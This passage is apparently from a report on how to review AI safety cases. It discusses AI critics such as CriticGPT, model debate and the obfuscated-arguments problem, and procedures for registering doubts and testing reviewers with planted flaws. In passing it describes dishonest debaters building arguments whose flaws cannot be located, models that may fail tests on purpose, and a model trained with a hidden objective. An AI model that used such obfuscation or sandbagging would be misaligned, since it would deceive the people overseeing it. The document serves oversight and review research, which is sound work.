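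Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 130 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Although the students hadn't copied from each other, they had found the same parts of the problem difficult, and some had made equivalent mistakes in the logic.

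All the students worked from one specification, which probably increased the overlap, and reviewers of AI safety cases will often be in the same position. A reviewer and a developer may have read the same papers on scheming, worked at the same companies and started from the same description of how the model will be used. If neither thinks of a hazard, their agreement is no evidence that it doesn't exist. Independent work still has some value. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that separately developed systems are more reliable together than alone, but they point out that engineers can't easily say by how much.

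The reactor simulations have a similar weakness. TRACE combines several older programs, including RELAP5, and NuScale's simulation program also belongs to the RELAP5 family. An error in their common ancestor could have affected both the company's calculation and the regulator's check.

Independent analysts can also disagree when none of them has made an obvious mistake. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. Their estimates of the odds of a red card for players with darker skin ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for players with lighter skin. The teams had made different but defensible choices, such as which other facts about the players to take into account. Neither their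 expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation.

Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) found a similar result in brain imaging. They asked 70 teams to test nine hypotheses on one set of scans, and no two teams processed the data in exactly the same way. For five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of teams reported a significant effect. A journal that commissioned one independent analysis of any of these five might have got either answer.

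So if a reviewer calculates that a release is three times as risky as the developer says, neither of them is necessarily wrong. Somebody has to compare the two analyses and find the choice that accounts for the difference. That can be worth doing, because the developer may not have known it made that choice, but it adds to the work.

This problem affects lists of hazards less than it affects estimates. When a reviewer adds a hazard that the developer overlooked, other people can usually check whether it is real, and it doesn't matter that a different reviewer would have added a different one.

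### How much analysis to do

The decision depends partly on what is at stake. Let $q$ be the probability that the developer has left out a serious hazard, $d$ the probability that the reviewer's own analysis would find it when criticism alone would not, and $L$ the expected loss if it stays in. The analysis is worth its cost $C$ if

$$q \times d \times L > C.$$

Suppose $q$ is 5%, $d$ is 30% and the analysis costs $500,000. If the omitted hazard has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in losses, then $L$ is $10 million and the expected benefit is only $150,000. If the losses would be $10 billion, the expected benefit is $1.5 million and the analysis is clearly worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and $q$ would be very hard to estimate for a real system. But the calculation shows that even a reviewer with a poor chance of finding anything can be worth paying when the possible harm is great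 enough.

Criticism alone is enough when the reviewer finds a flaw that defeats the case. The developer has the burden of proof, so the reviewer can send the argument back without establishing how dangerous the system is. Criticism can also be enough for acceptance if the harm would be small and reversible, or if the developer has made a minor change to a system whose hazards other people have already examined independently. A long record of accidents helps too, since reviewers can check the developer's list of hazards against it. This check is less useful for frontier AI, because the record is short and each new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't.

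**A partial analysis** is worth doing in most other cases where the reviewer might accept the safety case. The kind that takes the least effort is a list of hazards written before reading the case. A reasonable way to start is with the first steps of the framework by Clymer and colleagues, which are to describe everything the developer will deploy, including people and ordinary software, and then to identify unacceptable outcomes. Reviewers can do this from a description of the planned release. Afterwards, they can compare their list with the developer's hazard log, which Feakins and colleagues recommend for tracking each hazard and the developer's response to it.

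A reviewer can also use the list to test a claim that every inability argument needs. Clymer and colleagues say that a developer's red team will inevitably miss some ways of causing harm, so the developer has to show that the team is good enough compared with the people who will try to cause it. If one reviewer, in an afternoon, thinks of a workable method that the red team missed, that claim is doubtful.

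With more time, reviewers can repeat the calculation or experiment on which the conclusion most depends. For the 50-test case, they would do a few dozen runs with the missing tools, without rebuilding the developer's whole set of tests.

Reviewers need a full analysis of their own when wrongly accepting the safety case could cause severe and irreversible harm, and the developer's evidence comes from a single team or method that could have failed without anyone noticing. This makes most sense if the reviewers have real access to the system and bring different methods or expertise. A second team with the same background, running similar tests, could easily work for several months and miss the same hazard as the developer.

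## Can AI critics help people review safety cases?

A model can list objections to a safety case in minutes, while a second team of people can take months to go through it. A reviewer can then run the model again or try a different one.

A reviewer could use a model as a critic that lists possible flaws for them to check. Two models could also debate, one defending the safety case and the other attacking it, while a person judges. A model could also give the verdict itself, but a verdict without reasons would give the reviewer nothing to check. In the invented 50-test case, a critic might point out the missing tools, and the reviewer could then confirm the objection. In a debate, the defender could reply that the tools make little difference, and the attacker would have to show otherwise.

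### CriticGPT

OpenAI tried the critic approach on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to read a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, quote the suspicious lines and explain what was wrong with them.

The researchers needed bugs whose location they knew, so they paid contractors to add subtle ones to code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the planted bugs harder to find.

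Other contractors reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these contractors did, and raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. Raters preferred the models' critiques only 63% of the time for ChatGPT's own mistakes, but a person had already found each of those, so they were easier for people to catch. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the Python libraries. The researchers accept that some people could surely beat the models.

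The models also reported many bugs that didn't exist, far more than people did. CriticGPT reported fewer of these than ChatGPT, but still many. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more nonexistent ones, and the researchers didn't know what balance would help people most.

In another test, contractors started from a critique that CriticGPT had written. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more complete than those by people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, so the contractors helped mostly by removing errors. A safety reviewer who starts from a model's list may also remove its mistakes without noticing what it left out, much as the students with an incomplete fault tree hardly allowed for the missing branches.

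A critic can be valuable even if it only narrows down which claims to check. Suppose a safety case makes 200 claims, of which 4 have serious flaws, and a critic objects to 3 of those 4 and to 20 of the 196 sound ones. The reviewer then has 23 objections to check instead of 200 claims. If the reviewer confirms all 3 real flaws and mistakenly accepts 4 of the false objections, the developer receives 7 objections, 3 of them real. Finding 3 of the 4 flaws is much better than the *BMJ* reviewers' rate of about 30% would suggest for a person working alone. But the critic missed the fourth flaw, and a reviewer who has worked through 23 objections may feel that the review was thorough.

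McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

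The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had objected to, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general. Picking out suspicious answers is useful in itself, but some of the difference may also come from critiques leading people to rate answers lower than they deserved. Nobody had planted the flaws in these answers, so there was no list of known flaws to check the ratings against.

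The code in the study was also short, and McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread across many lines. A safety case's worst flaw may lie in how two documents relate. In the 50-test case, for example, the test protocol and the release plan are each fine on their own.

### Debates between models

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a model read a short story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but saw quotations that software had checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges chose it 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

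These are large improvements, but the judges had a lot to gain, because without the debate they were answering questions about a story they had never seen. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks that year, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

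Some safety reviewers can't see the material they need to judge, while others can. An outsider who isn't allowed to read a developer's logs is like the debate judge who can't read the story, and could benefit from a debate between two models that can quote the logs, provided that somebody checks the quotations. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case could read the whole published argument but needed help thinking about it. The evidence for debate is weaker in that situation.

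A later experiment is closer to safety review in one respect, because its judges already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Judges who watched two models debate were about 10% more accurate than those who heard from one. The improvement was about 15% for people with mainstream views and 5% for sceptics. Debate therefore helped less when the judge's starting beliefs were more likely to be wrong, which is a worry if a reviewer already expects a model to be safe. However, other people had already established whether these claims were true, and a debater could cite their evidence, but nobody has done this work for a new model's safety.

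### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate relies on the honest debater being able to point to the mistake in the other side's argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could tell where. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

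They illustrate it with factoring. A computer can quickly establish that a number several hundred digits long has factors without finding any of them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number has no factors, because it has none below some value $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these two statements must be false, but can't say which without factoring the number. Whichever one they challenge, the dishonest debater can split that range in two and make the same claim about each part.

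Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factoring is so much harder than testing for factors. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They assume it, argue that it supports their answer, and repeat. After enough rounds, they have probably made several false assumptions, which they can use to argue for almost anything. Questioning the debater doesn't help, because they don't know which assumptions are false either.

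The judge sees a complicated argument that one debater considers reliable and the other thinks probably contains a mistake somewhere. An honest argument can look the same to the judge if an opponent claims, without evidence, that it must contain a mistake. Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

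Safety cases can be long enough for this to matter. One for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*. Even a developer who sincerely believes that a model is safe could produce the same kind of argument by filling a case with plausible assumptions.

A safety reviewer has one advantage over the judge of a debate, because the burden of proof lets them reject any argument that is too long to check. But they will then reject sound arguments too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes, and they believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind. Experts are often justifiably confident of things they can't prove to a layperson step by step.

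### Estimating instead of locating

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules, which no longer require the critic to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into sub-claims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until the question is small enough for a person to answer. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimator's probabilities turn out to be, but only if it correctly said whether they were too high or too low.

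Suppose the prover makes 10 sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. Under the older rules, the critic had to guess, with a 1 in 10 chance of being right. Now the estimator can give each sub-claim a 90% probability of being true, which is compatible with concluding that the argument as a whole fails. If the prover picks a sub-claim at random, it will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gets little reward.

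Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always hold a dishonest prover to a low score, on average, using not much more computing power than the prover. The difficulty is that an honest prover can lose too, because the estimator can also give low probabilities to true sub-claims. To win, the honest prover has to be able to answer every sub-question that comes up, and its argument must be stable. Roughly, if each sub-claim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then the conclusion drawn from them must satisfy

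$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some small number $\rho$. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4.

Under these rules, a safety case built on overlapping safeguards is much easier to defend than one that needs a long list of things to go right, because its $\rho$ is lower. If a release is safe only when all 12 listed hazards are under control, an error about any one of them changes the conclusion. Those errors could all occur in different circumstances, so $\rho$ is 12. If any one of three safeguards would be enough to prevent the harm, the conclusion changes only when all three fail together. That can happen no more often than the first one fails, so $\rho$ is 1.

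The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth to which the prover splits the claim. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$ that is only 1/256, so training would have to rely on a weak signal. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims at each level, which limits the prover to a few at a time.

The new rules reject arguments that are correct but unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and a safety reviewer would probably agree. But it leaves half of the original problem unsolved, because Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell long, fragile, honest arguments from dishonest ones, and the new rules reject both.

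The theorem also assumes that everyone accepts the rule for getting from the sub-claims to the conclusion, and that the person at the end answers the small question correctly. In a safety case, reviewers often dispute this rule. If the developer's rule is that a release is safe when 12 hazards are under control, the two models can debate each hazard at length without mentioning a thirteenth. The prover could add "this list is complete" as a sub-claim, but it is hard to see how splitting up that claim would produce a question a person could easily answer.

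So far the case for these rules is theoretical. The first version of the paper, posted in June 2025, had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three people now listed as authors found the error and fixed it. Finding the flaw and constructing a successful alternative took specialists, even though the argument was far more precise than any safety case.

### Tests on real assurance cases

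An assurance case is the same kind of structured argument as a safety case, but it can also be about security or reliability. Safety engineers have started asking AI models to criticise assurance cases.

In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5, already an old model, claims from two cases and asked it for defeaters. One case was about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and the other was about a small drone's battery. Human analysts had already listed 123 defeaters for the two cases. Researchers compared the lists and found that the model had fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17, or about 14%.

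The model did worst at questioning the assumptions behind a claim. One CERN claim is that the system will dump the beam only if it loses a 10 MHz signal. The analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar signal might mislead the system. The model accepted the signal without question, which is the same kind of mistake as accepting that 50 tests without tools were the right tests.

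The model also suggested five defeaters for the drone that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might use up its battery dodging external interference, such as attacking birds, which are a real danger to drones. Others were far-fetched or repetitive, such as objections about budgets. Gohar and Lutz don't report how many of the suggestions were useless. Their test measures how many known doubts a model can reproduce, which is valuable, but a model could score well by listing every doubt it can generate. A doubt on the analysts' list also isn't necessarily a flaw in the system, since it's reasonable to ask whether the battery monitor is inaccurate even if it turns out to be fine.

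Viger and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write defeaters for the CERN system and for a car's adaptive cruise control, and two reviewers rated them. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reanalysed the ratings. It reports 75 defeaters for the cruise control and 97 for CERN, which makes 172, though in one place it gives the total as 171. Each defeater had to describe the flaw, where it was and why it mattered. The reviewers scored each part 0 if it was missing or unsuitable, 1 if generic, and 2 if specific and reasonable.

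The marks were high. For the "why" part, each reviewer gave the top mark to about 70% of the defeaters, but they often disagreed about which ones. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it is | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

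The reviewers gave the same mark to 42 of 75 defeaters (56%) on why a flaw in the cruise control case mattered. Two people assigning the same mix of marks at random would have agreed on 57%.

Even perfect agreement would not have established that the flaws were real, because these ratings measure plausibility, which is also what a fluent model is best at producing. One defeater was that the CERN system relies totally on one set of monitors to detect dangerous beam losses. The description of the flaw and its location got top marks, but the marking scheme didn't cover whether the defeater was correct, which depends on how the monitors and their backups work.

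Rohlinger and colleagues responded to the disagreement by training a program to do the rating. On the defeaters the reviewers had disputed, the program gave the top mark for "why" to 40 of 42 in the cruise control case and 46 of 50 in the CERN case. It seems to have learned that people usually give high marks. That makes the ratings more consistent but no more informative about which defeaters to take seriously.

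Yu and colleagues tested models on full reviews, including the verdict. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash four published cases written in Goal Structuring Notation and collected 960 reviews. Each model scored the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed) on four criteria, such as whether the argument is well formed and whether it stands up to criticism.

On individual cases, the models agreed about as often as chance would predict, and sometimes less, although their average scores were similar, mostly close to 3. A reviewer who asked one of these models for a verdict would have learned more about how that model tends to score than about the case.

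Yu and colleagues had no reference list of flaws for the written reviews, so they could not calculate how many real flaws the models found or how many they made up. Instead, one assessor rated all 960 reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. The models did much better with step-by-step instructions than with a simple request, which often produced generic advice.

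Some errors in the cases could have been used to check the models' criticisms. The case for a hospital pump that delivers painkillers has two goals labelled G3. The goal about giving too much of the drug has no supporting evidence, but the one about giving too little does. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the missing evidence. Gemini's objection reads just as well, but it wrongly reported that both goals were unsupported. All four models overlooked some unfinished parts of the cases and raised objections about outside documents that the researchers hadn't given them.

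Models have improved a great deal since these tests. The Claude Opus 4.8 reviewer that criticised AI-written research papers raised many of the same objections as human experts, so a current model would probably do better on all three tests. But the scoring problem will probably get worse as critics improve, because their false objections will be harder to recognise and ratings of how reasonable an objection looks will be even less reliable as a measure of whether it is right.

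### When the critic is persuasive

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models persuaded people better than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In an earlier study of political persuasion with nearly 77,000 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

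Deciding whether to donate is very different from checking a test protocol, and a safety reviewer has time to look things up. But developers may train critics in a way that rewards persuasion. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on contractors' ratings of its critiques, which could have rewarded critiques that sounded right but were wrong. The planted bugs limited this, because raters knew of at least one real flaw and could check whether the critique mentioned it. A company that trained a critic on real safety cases would rarely have a known flaw to check for.

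A reviewer who drops a real objection because of a model's argument may approve a dangerous release, while one who accepts a false objection may only make the developer run an unnecessary test. This is a reason to be more careful with a model used to defend a safety case than with one used to criticise it. False objections still matter, because a reviewer who has checked 20 of them may dismiss the next objection even if it is real.

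Supporters of debate answer that persuasive models on opposite sides will correct each other, because each has an incentive to expose the other's false statements. Khan and colleagues found that human and model judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which gives this some support. But each debate was about a story that both debaters had read, so the honest one could quote text that contradicted the other's false statements. The supporters' answer is much weaker for obfuscated arguments, where the honest side has nothing to quote. It is weaker still for omissions, because two copies of one model will tend to overlook the same hazard.

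Reviewers can also limit how much an AI critic persuades them by asking it for evidence without its explanation or verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports an experiment in which people checked facts with help from an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Their level of trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. In the 50-test case, such an assistant would show the test protocol's list of tools next to the release plan's and leave the reviewer to find the difference.

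## How should a review be organised and its reviewers tested?

People and AI critics can both produce long lists of objections. Somebody then has to decide which ones matter, get them answered and make a decision. Safety engineers have published methods for parts of this work, but nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure against an ordinary careful reading. The case for the following order is therefore the reason for each step and what has gone wrong in reviews that skipped it:

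1. Fix the decision and its scope.
2. Have the reviewers read the case separately.
3. Pool their doubts in one register.
4. Rate how serious each doubt is.
5. Test the evidence.
6. Get the author's reply.
7. Have someone who is neither author nor critic adjudicate.
8. Publish what is still open.

### The decision and its scope

A safety case that is good enough for one decision can be useless for another. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots share factory floors and laboratories with people. Its chief executive wants staff to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom had already reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming safety case, tried to reuse that case for RobotCorp.

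Even a flawless version of DeepMind's argument would not have answered RobotCorp's question. DeepMind had argued about use inside Google, under Google's oversight, and the earlier reviewers had taken "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million, and the company also had to consider the risk of robots injuring people.

The team could not justify general use of the model, so they narrowed the decision to its use as a coding agent for the product developers. They then changed the question to whether the company should invest in better controls before deciding on deployment. Barrett and colleagues count this flexibility as a strength of their method, and it saved them from finishing a hopeless argument. But reviewers have to record every such change, or the company may later treat approval to invest as approval to deploy.

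Before a review starts, Barrett and colleagues want a named decision, a person accountable for it, and a statement of its purpose and the consequences of a mistake. The decision may be whether to deploy the system, but *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, also lists whether to change the system, collect more evidence or retire it.

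In the invented 50-test case, the question might be, "May we give this model, with web search and a code interpreter, to anyone with an account for the next 12 months?" A reviewer who reads that question next to the test protocol has a good chance of noticing that the tests left out those tools. This is also the time for reviewers to write their own list of hazards, before they see the developer's list, which could narrow their thinking.

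### Reading the case separately

Reviewers should write down their doubts before they talk to each other. Otherwise the first person to speak can steer everyone towards the same part of the argument, and a group that already agrees tends to become more confident as it talks. Separate notes also make it possible to estimate how much the group has missed.

In 2007 Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at York, proposed an order for the reading itself, which SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2018) restates:

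- *Comprehension*: find the claims, the evidence and the links between them.
- *Well-formedness*: look for circular reasoning, claims with nothing beneath them, and evidence with no clear purpose.
- *Expressive sufficiency*: check that the author has explained each step and term well enough for a reader to judge it.
- *Criticism and defeat*: ask whether the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion.

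Each stage is harder than the one before and depends on it, so a reviewer who gets stuck should send the case back. An argument that looks weak may only be badly explained. Some cases are so unclear that reviewers need what the Standard calls "industrial archaeology" to find the argument, and they use up whole rounds of comments on presentation. For a case written in ordinary prose, the Standard suggests redrawing the argument as a diagram, which quickly shows when a reviewer hasn't understood it.

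The 50-test case would pass the well-formedness check, because its claim has evidence beneath it. It would not pass the next stage, because the developer never wrote down why failing 50 tests means the model will fail in use. Asking the developer for that explanation might be enough to expose the flaw.

For the last stage, the Standard lists six things to check: coverage, dependency, definition, directness, relevance and robustness. A relevance check, for example, would expose a claim about new software that rests on tests of an older version, and a dependency check would expose two pieces of evidence that rely on the same faulty model of the system. The Standard advises reviewers to name the problem, since "lack of coverage" helps an author more than "insufficient argument". They should go further and say which hazard or condition the evidence fails to cover.

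Kelly's order puts the search for facts the author left out last. The Standard describes this search as among the most difficult parts of the job, because it is open-ended and takes extensive knowledge of the field. A reviewer who starts with the diagram and runs short of time will skip it, which is another reason to list hazards before reading.

### A register of defeaters

The reviewers then combine their doubts in one list. The reason for the list comes from eliminative argumentation, a method that John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University from an idea of Francis Bacon's. Their paper *Eliminative Induction* argues that people are justified in believing a claim only to the extent that they have eliminated reasons to doubt it. A successful test supports a claim only once somebody has said which doubt it removes.

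Their example is a medical device with a keypad. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous, and there are two pieces of evidence. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and logs from trials show no mistakes by users. Goodenough and colleagues list six doubts:

| Evidence | Doubt | Eliminated? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | The experts reviewed an old version of the design | Yes |
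| Expert review | The review process was poor | Yes |
| Trial logs | The logs are inaccurate | Yes |
| Trial logs | There were too few trials | Yes |
| Trial logs | The users were not typical | No |
| Trial logs | The conditions were not typical | No |

The result is written 4|6, read "four out of six", and means that two of the six known doubts remain. It is not a fraction or a probability, so it doesn't mean that the claim is 67% likely to be true. One of the two remaining doubts, that the conditions were not typical, is the same kind as the missing tools in the 50-test case.

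The count is easy to manipulate. A developer could add 20 silly doubts, dismiss them all and report 24|26. Goodenough and colleagues say that the total is "not so interesting" and that reviewers should look at the doubts that remain. But these include only doubts that somebody thought of, so a case that nobody has questioned has none remaining. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes an eliminative argument as one that identifies all sources of doubt, but nobody could confirm that all of them had been found. The earlier paper says, more realistically, that people can always raise further doubts and that they stop when the remaining ones no longer seem credible.

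A register for the 50-test case might start like this:

| Doubt | Raised by | What would settle it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 runs are too few | A, B and C | About 3,000 runs | Open |
| The grading script marked successes as failures | B | Reading a sample of the logs | Eliminated |
| The tests withheld tools that users will have | C | Runs with those tools | Open |
| The model failed on purpose | C | No agreed method | Open |

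The column of names shows that only one person noticed the tools. If the group had discussed the case before writing anything down, the three people who agreed about the sample size could easily have talked over her. The register also needs a place to record doubts about the whole approach. DeepMind's reviewers lost sight of such doubts when they went through the argument claim by claim.

### Severity and evidence

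If the developer now ran 3,000 more tests without tools, the count would improve from 1|4 to 2|4, but the most serious flaw would remain. So the reviewers have to rate each doubt, and they should judge separately whether the conclusion would still follow if the doubt were justified and how likely the doubt is to be justified.

Neither answer should depend on what the reviewer already believes about the overall risk, whereas METR's "critical" rating does. A register can record the damage to the argument in one column and the reviewer's estimate of the risk in another.

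Reviewers can also use severity to decide which evidence to check first. According to SCSC, they should check that each item exists and supports the claim above it. If a case claims that engineers have closed every hazard in the log, a reviewer has to read the log. That simple check should have stopped the Nimrod safety case, because many of its hazards were still open.

Checking a few items at random is also worthwhile. Suppose a case cites 200 pieces of evidence, of which 10 are defective. Reviewers who pick 20 at random have about a 66% chance of including at least one defective item. If they find several, they have good reason to distrust the items they didn't check.

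### The reply and the adjudicator

Authors know things about the system that reviewers don't, and some objections are wrong. For each objection, the author can fix the argument, supply evidence, narrow the claim or explain why the objection fails. Yuan and Kelly have proposed using dialectics, the study of structured argument between two sides, to help people review safety arguments.

The exchange needs limits in both directions. In SCSC's example, someone concludes that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the car is travelling at 80 miles an hour. The conclusion doesn't follow if the car is on a private road. A critic can always invent such an exception, so SCSC warns against seeking a level of certainty that no safety case can reach. The critic should have to give some reason to think that this car might be on a private road.

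Authors shouldn't be able to close a doubt about the evidence by rewording the claim. If the register keeps the original wording of both the claim and the doubt, readers can see what the authors have changed.

An adjudicator other than the author or the critic then has to decide which replies succeed, since the author wants approval and the critic has defended the objection. The adjudicator doesn't need to repeat the review, because checking one objection against one reply takes far less time than finding the objection did. If the adjudicator can't tell who is right, the doubt stays open, because the burden of proof is on the developer. The verdict on the case can be sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient.

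The adjudicator's independence matters most when a doubt is serious and hard to settle, such as whether the model failed the tests on purpose. A manager who has promised customers a release date is a bad choice of adjudicator, and so is someone who has campaigned against the release.

Publishing the open doubts helps people who took no part in the review. A company like RobotCorp could see which of the developer's assumptions it has to check for its own use, and the next reviewers could see whether the developer has carried an old problem over to a new model. Details that would help an attacker should stay private, but the published version can still give the number and severity of the doubts withheld.

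### Testing reviewers on all four tasks

A company can test its reviewers, human or AI, before it relies on them. The basic method is to plant known flaws, as in the *BMJ* trials. To test all four tasks, the organisers also need cases without a planted flaw, and a system that comes without a safety case:

| Task | What the reviewers get | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Cases with one serious planted flaw, mixed with sound ones | Share of flawed cases rejected, minus share of sound cases rejected |
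| Flaw finding | The same cases | Share of planted flaws named and explained, and the number of false objections |
| Alternative | A flawed case they have already judged | New critics attack the repaired argument without knowing who wrote it |
| Independent construction | A different system, with access but no safety case | Share of known hazards found, and how the argument stands up to the same critics |

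Including sound cases in the test prevents a harsh reviewer from passing as a good one. The score is the percentage of flawed cases rejected minus the percentage of sound cases rejected. A reviewer who rejects all 10 flawed cases and all 10 sound ones scores 0, while one who rejects 8 flawed cases and 3 sound ones scores 80 − 30 = 50 points. Ten cases of each kind are too few to rank individuals, because a reviewer who rejects 8 of 10 flawed cases could have a true rejection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. A test this small is better suited to comparing groups or methods than individuals.

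The controls are hard to write because nobody can certify that a real AI safety case is sound. One solution is to write narrow claims about small systems whose behaviour the organisers know completely. Another is to make two copies of a realistic case, plant a flaw in one, and give each reviewer only one copy. Both copies will contain any unknown flaws in the case, so a difference between the two groups' verdicts shows the effect of the planted flaw.

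Organisers should test reviewers with planted omissions as well as planted mistakes. To plant an omission, they have to remove a hazard, its tests and every reference to it, or reviewers will notice the gap from what remains. Reviewers shouldn't know how many flaws to expect.

A reviewer who hasn't found the flaw in an argument can hardly repair it. After collecting the objections, the organisers could therefore tell a randomly chosen half of the reviewers what the flaw was, and then ask everyone for a better argument. If the informed half still write bad repairs, reviewers have difficulty with more than finding the flaw.

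Testing whether reviewers can construct a safety case independently requires a system with a known problem. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. The experiment suggests that access matters, though one unsuccessful team is weak evidence. A similar test could also compare teams that had read a misleading safety case with teams that hadn't.

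Tests can continue during real work. Airports add fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage to measure how many the screeners notice on an ordinary day. A developer could similarly plant flaws in real safety cases, as long as someone keeps a list of them and removes them all before the decision.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Planted flaws also give a rough estimate of how many real ones the reviewers have missed. Suppose reviewers find 4 of 10 planted flaws, or 40%, along with 6 real ones. If they find real flaws at the same rate, the total number of real flaws is

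$$\frac{6}{4/10} = 15,$$

and 9 are still in the case. With so few planted flaws, the estimate is very uncertain. A reviewer who finds 4 out of 10 could have a true rate between about 12% and 74%, and the total could then be anywhere from 8 to 49.

Organisers who would rather not plant anything can compare two people who read the case separately. Say one finds 12 real flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16. The Chapman formula is a version of the fish-counting method adjusted for small numbers:

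$$\frac{(12+1)(10+1)}{6+1} - 1 \approx 19.4.$$

So there are about 19 flaws in all, including about 3 that neither reviewer found. The standard error is also about 3, so a total of 25 would not be very surprising.

Both estimates are too low if the reviewers share blind spots. Suppose the case contains 10 more flaws that only someone who knows how intruders work would notice, and neither reviewer has that knowledge. Their lists would be the same as before, so the formula would still give 19, when the true number is about 29.

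Planted flaws don't solve this problem, because people can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, and they tend to choose flaws with a clear right answer. If reviewers find 40% of the planted flaws but only 20% of the real ones, and they have found 6 real flaws, then there are 30 real flaws in total, twice the 15 estimated from the planted ones.

Some errors push the second estimate up instead. Two reviewers will often raise different false objections, which reduces the overlap between their lists, so the organisers should count only flaws that the adjudicator has confirmed. The overlap also shrinks if one reviewer reads only the statistics and the other only the list of hazards. If a properly run comparison gives a high estimate, the organisers have good reason to review the case again, but they should not rely on a low estimate to end the review.

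### A test of understanding

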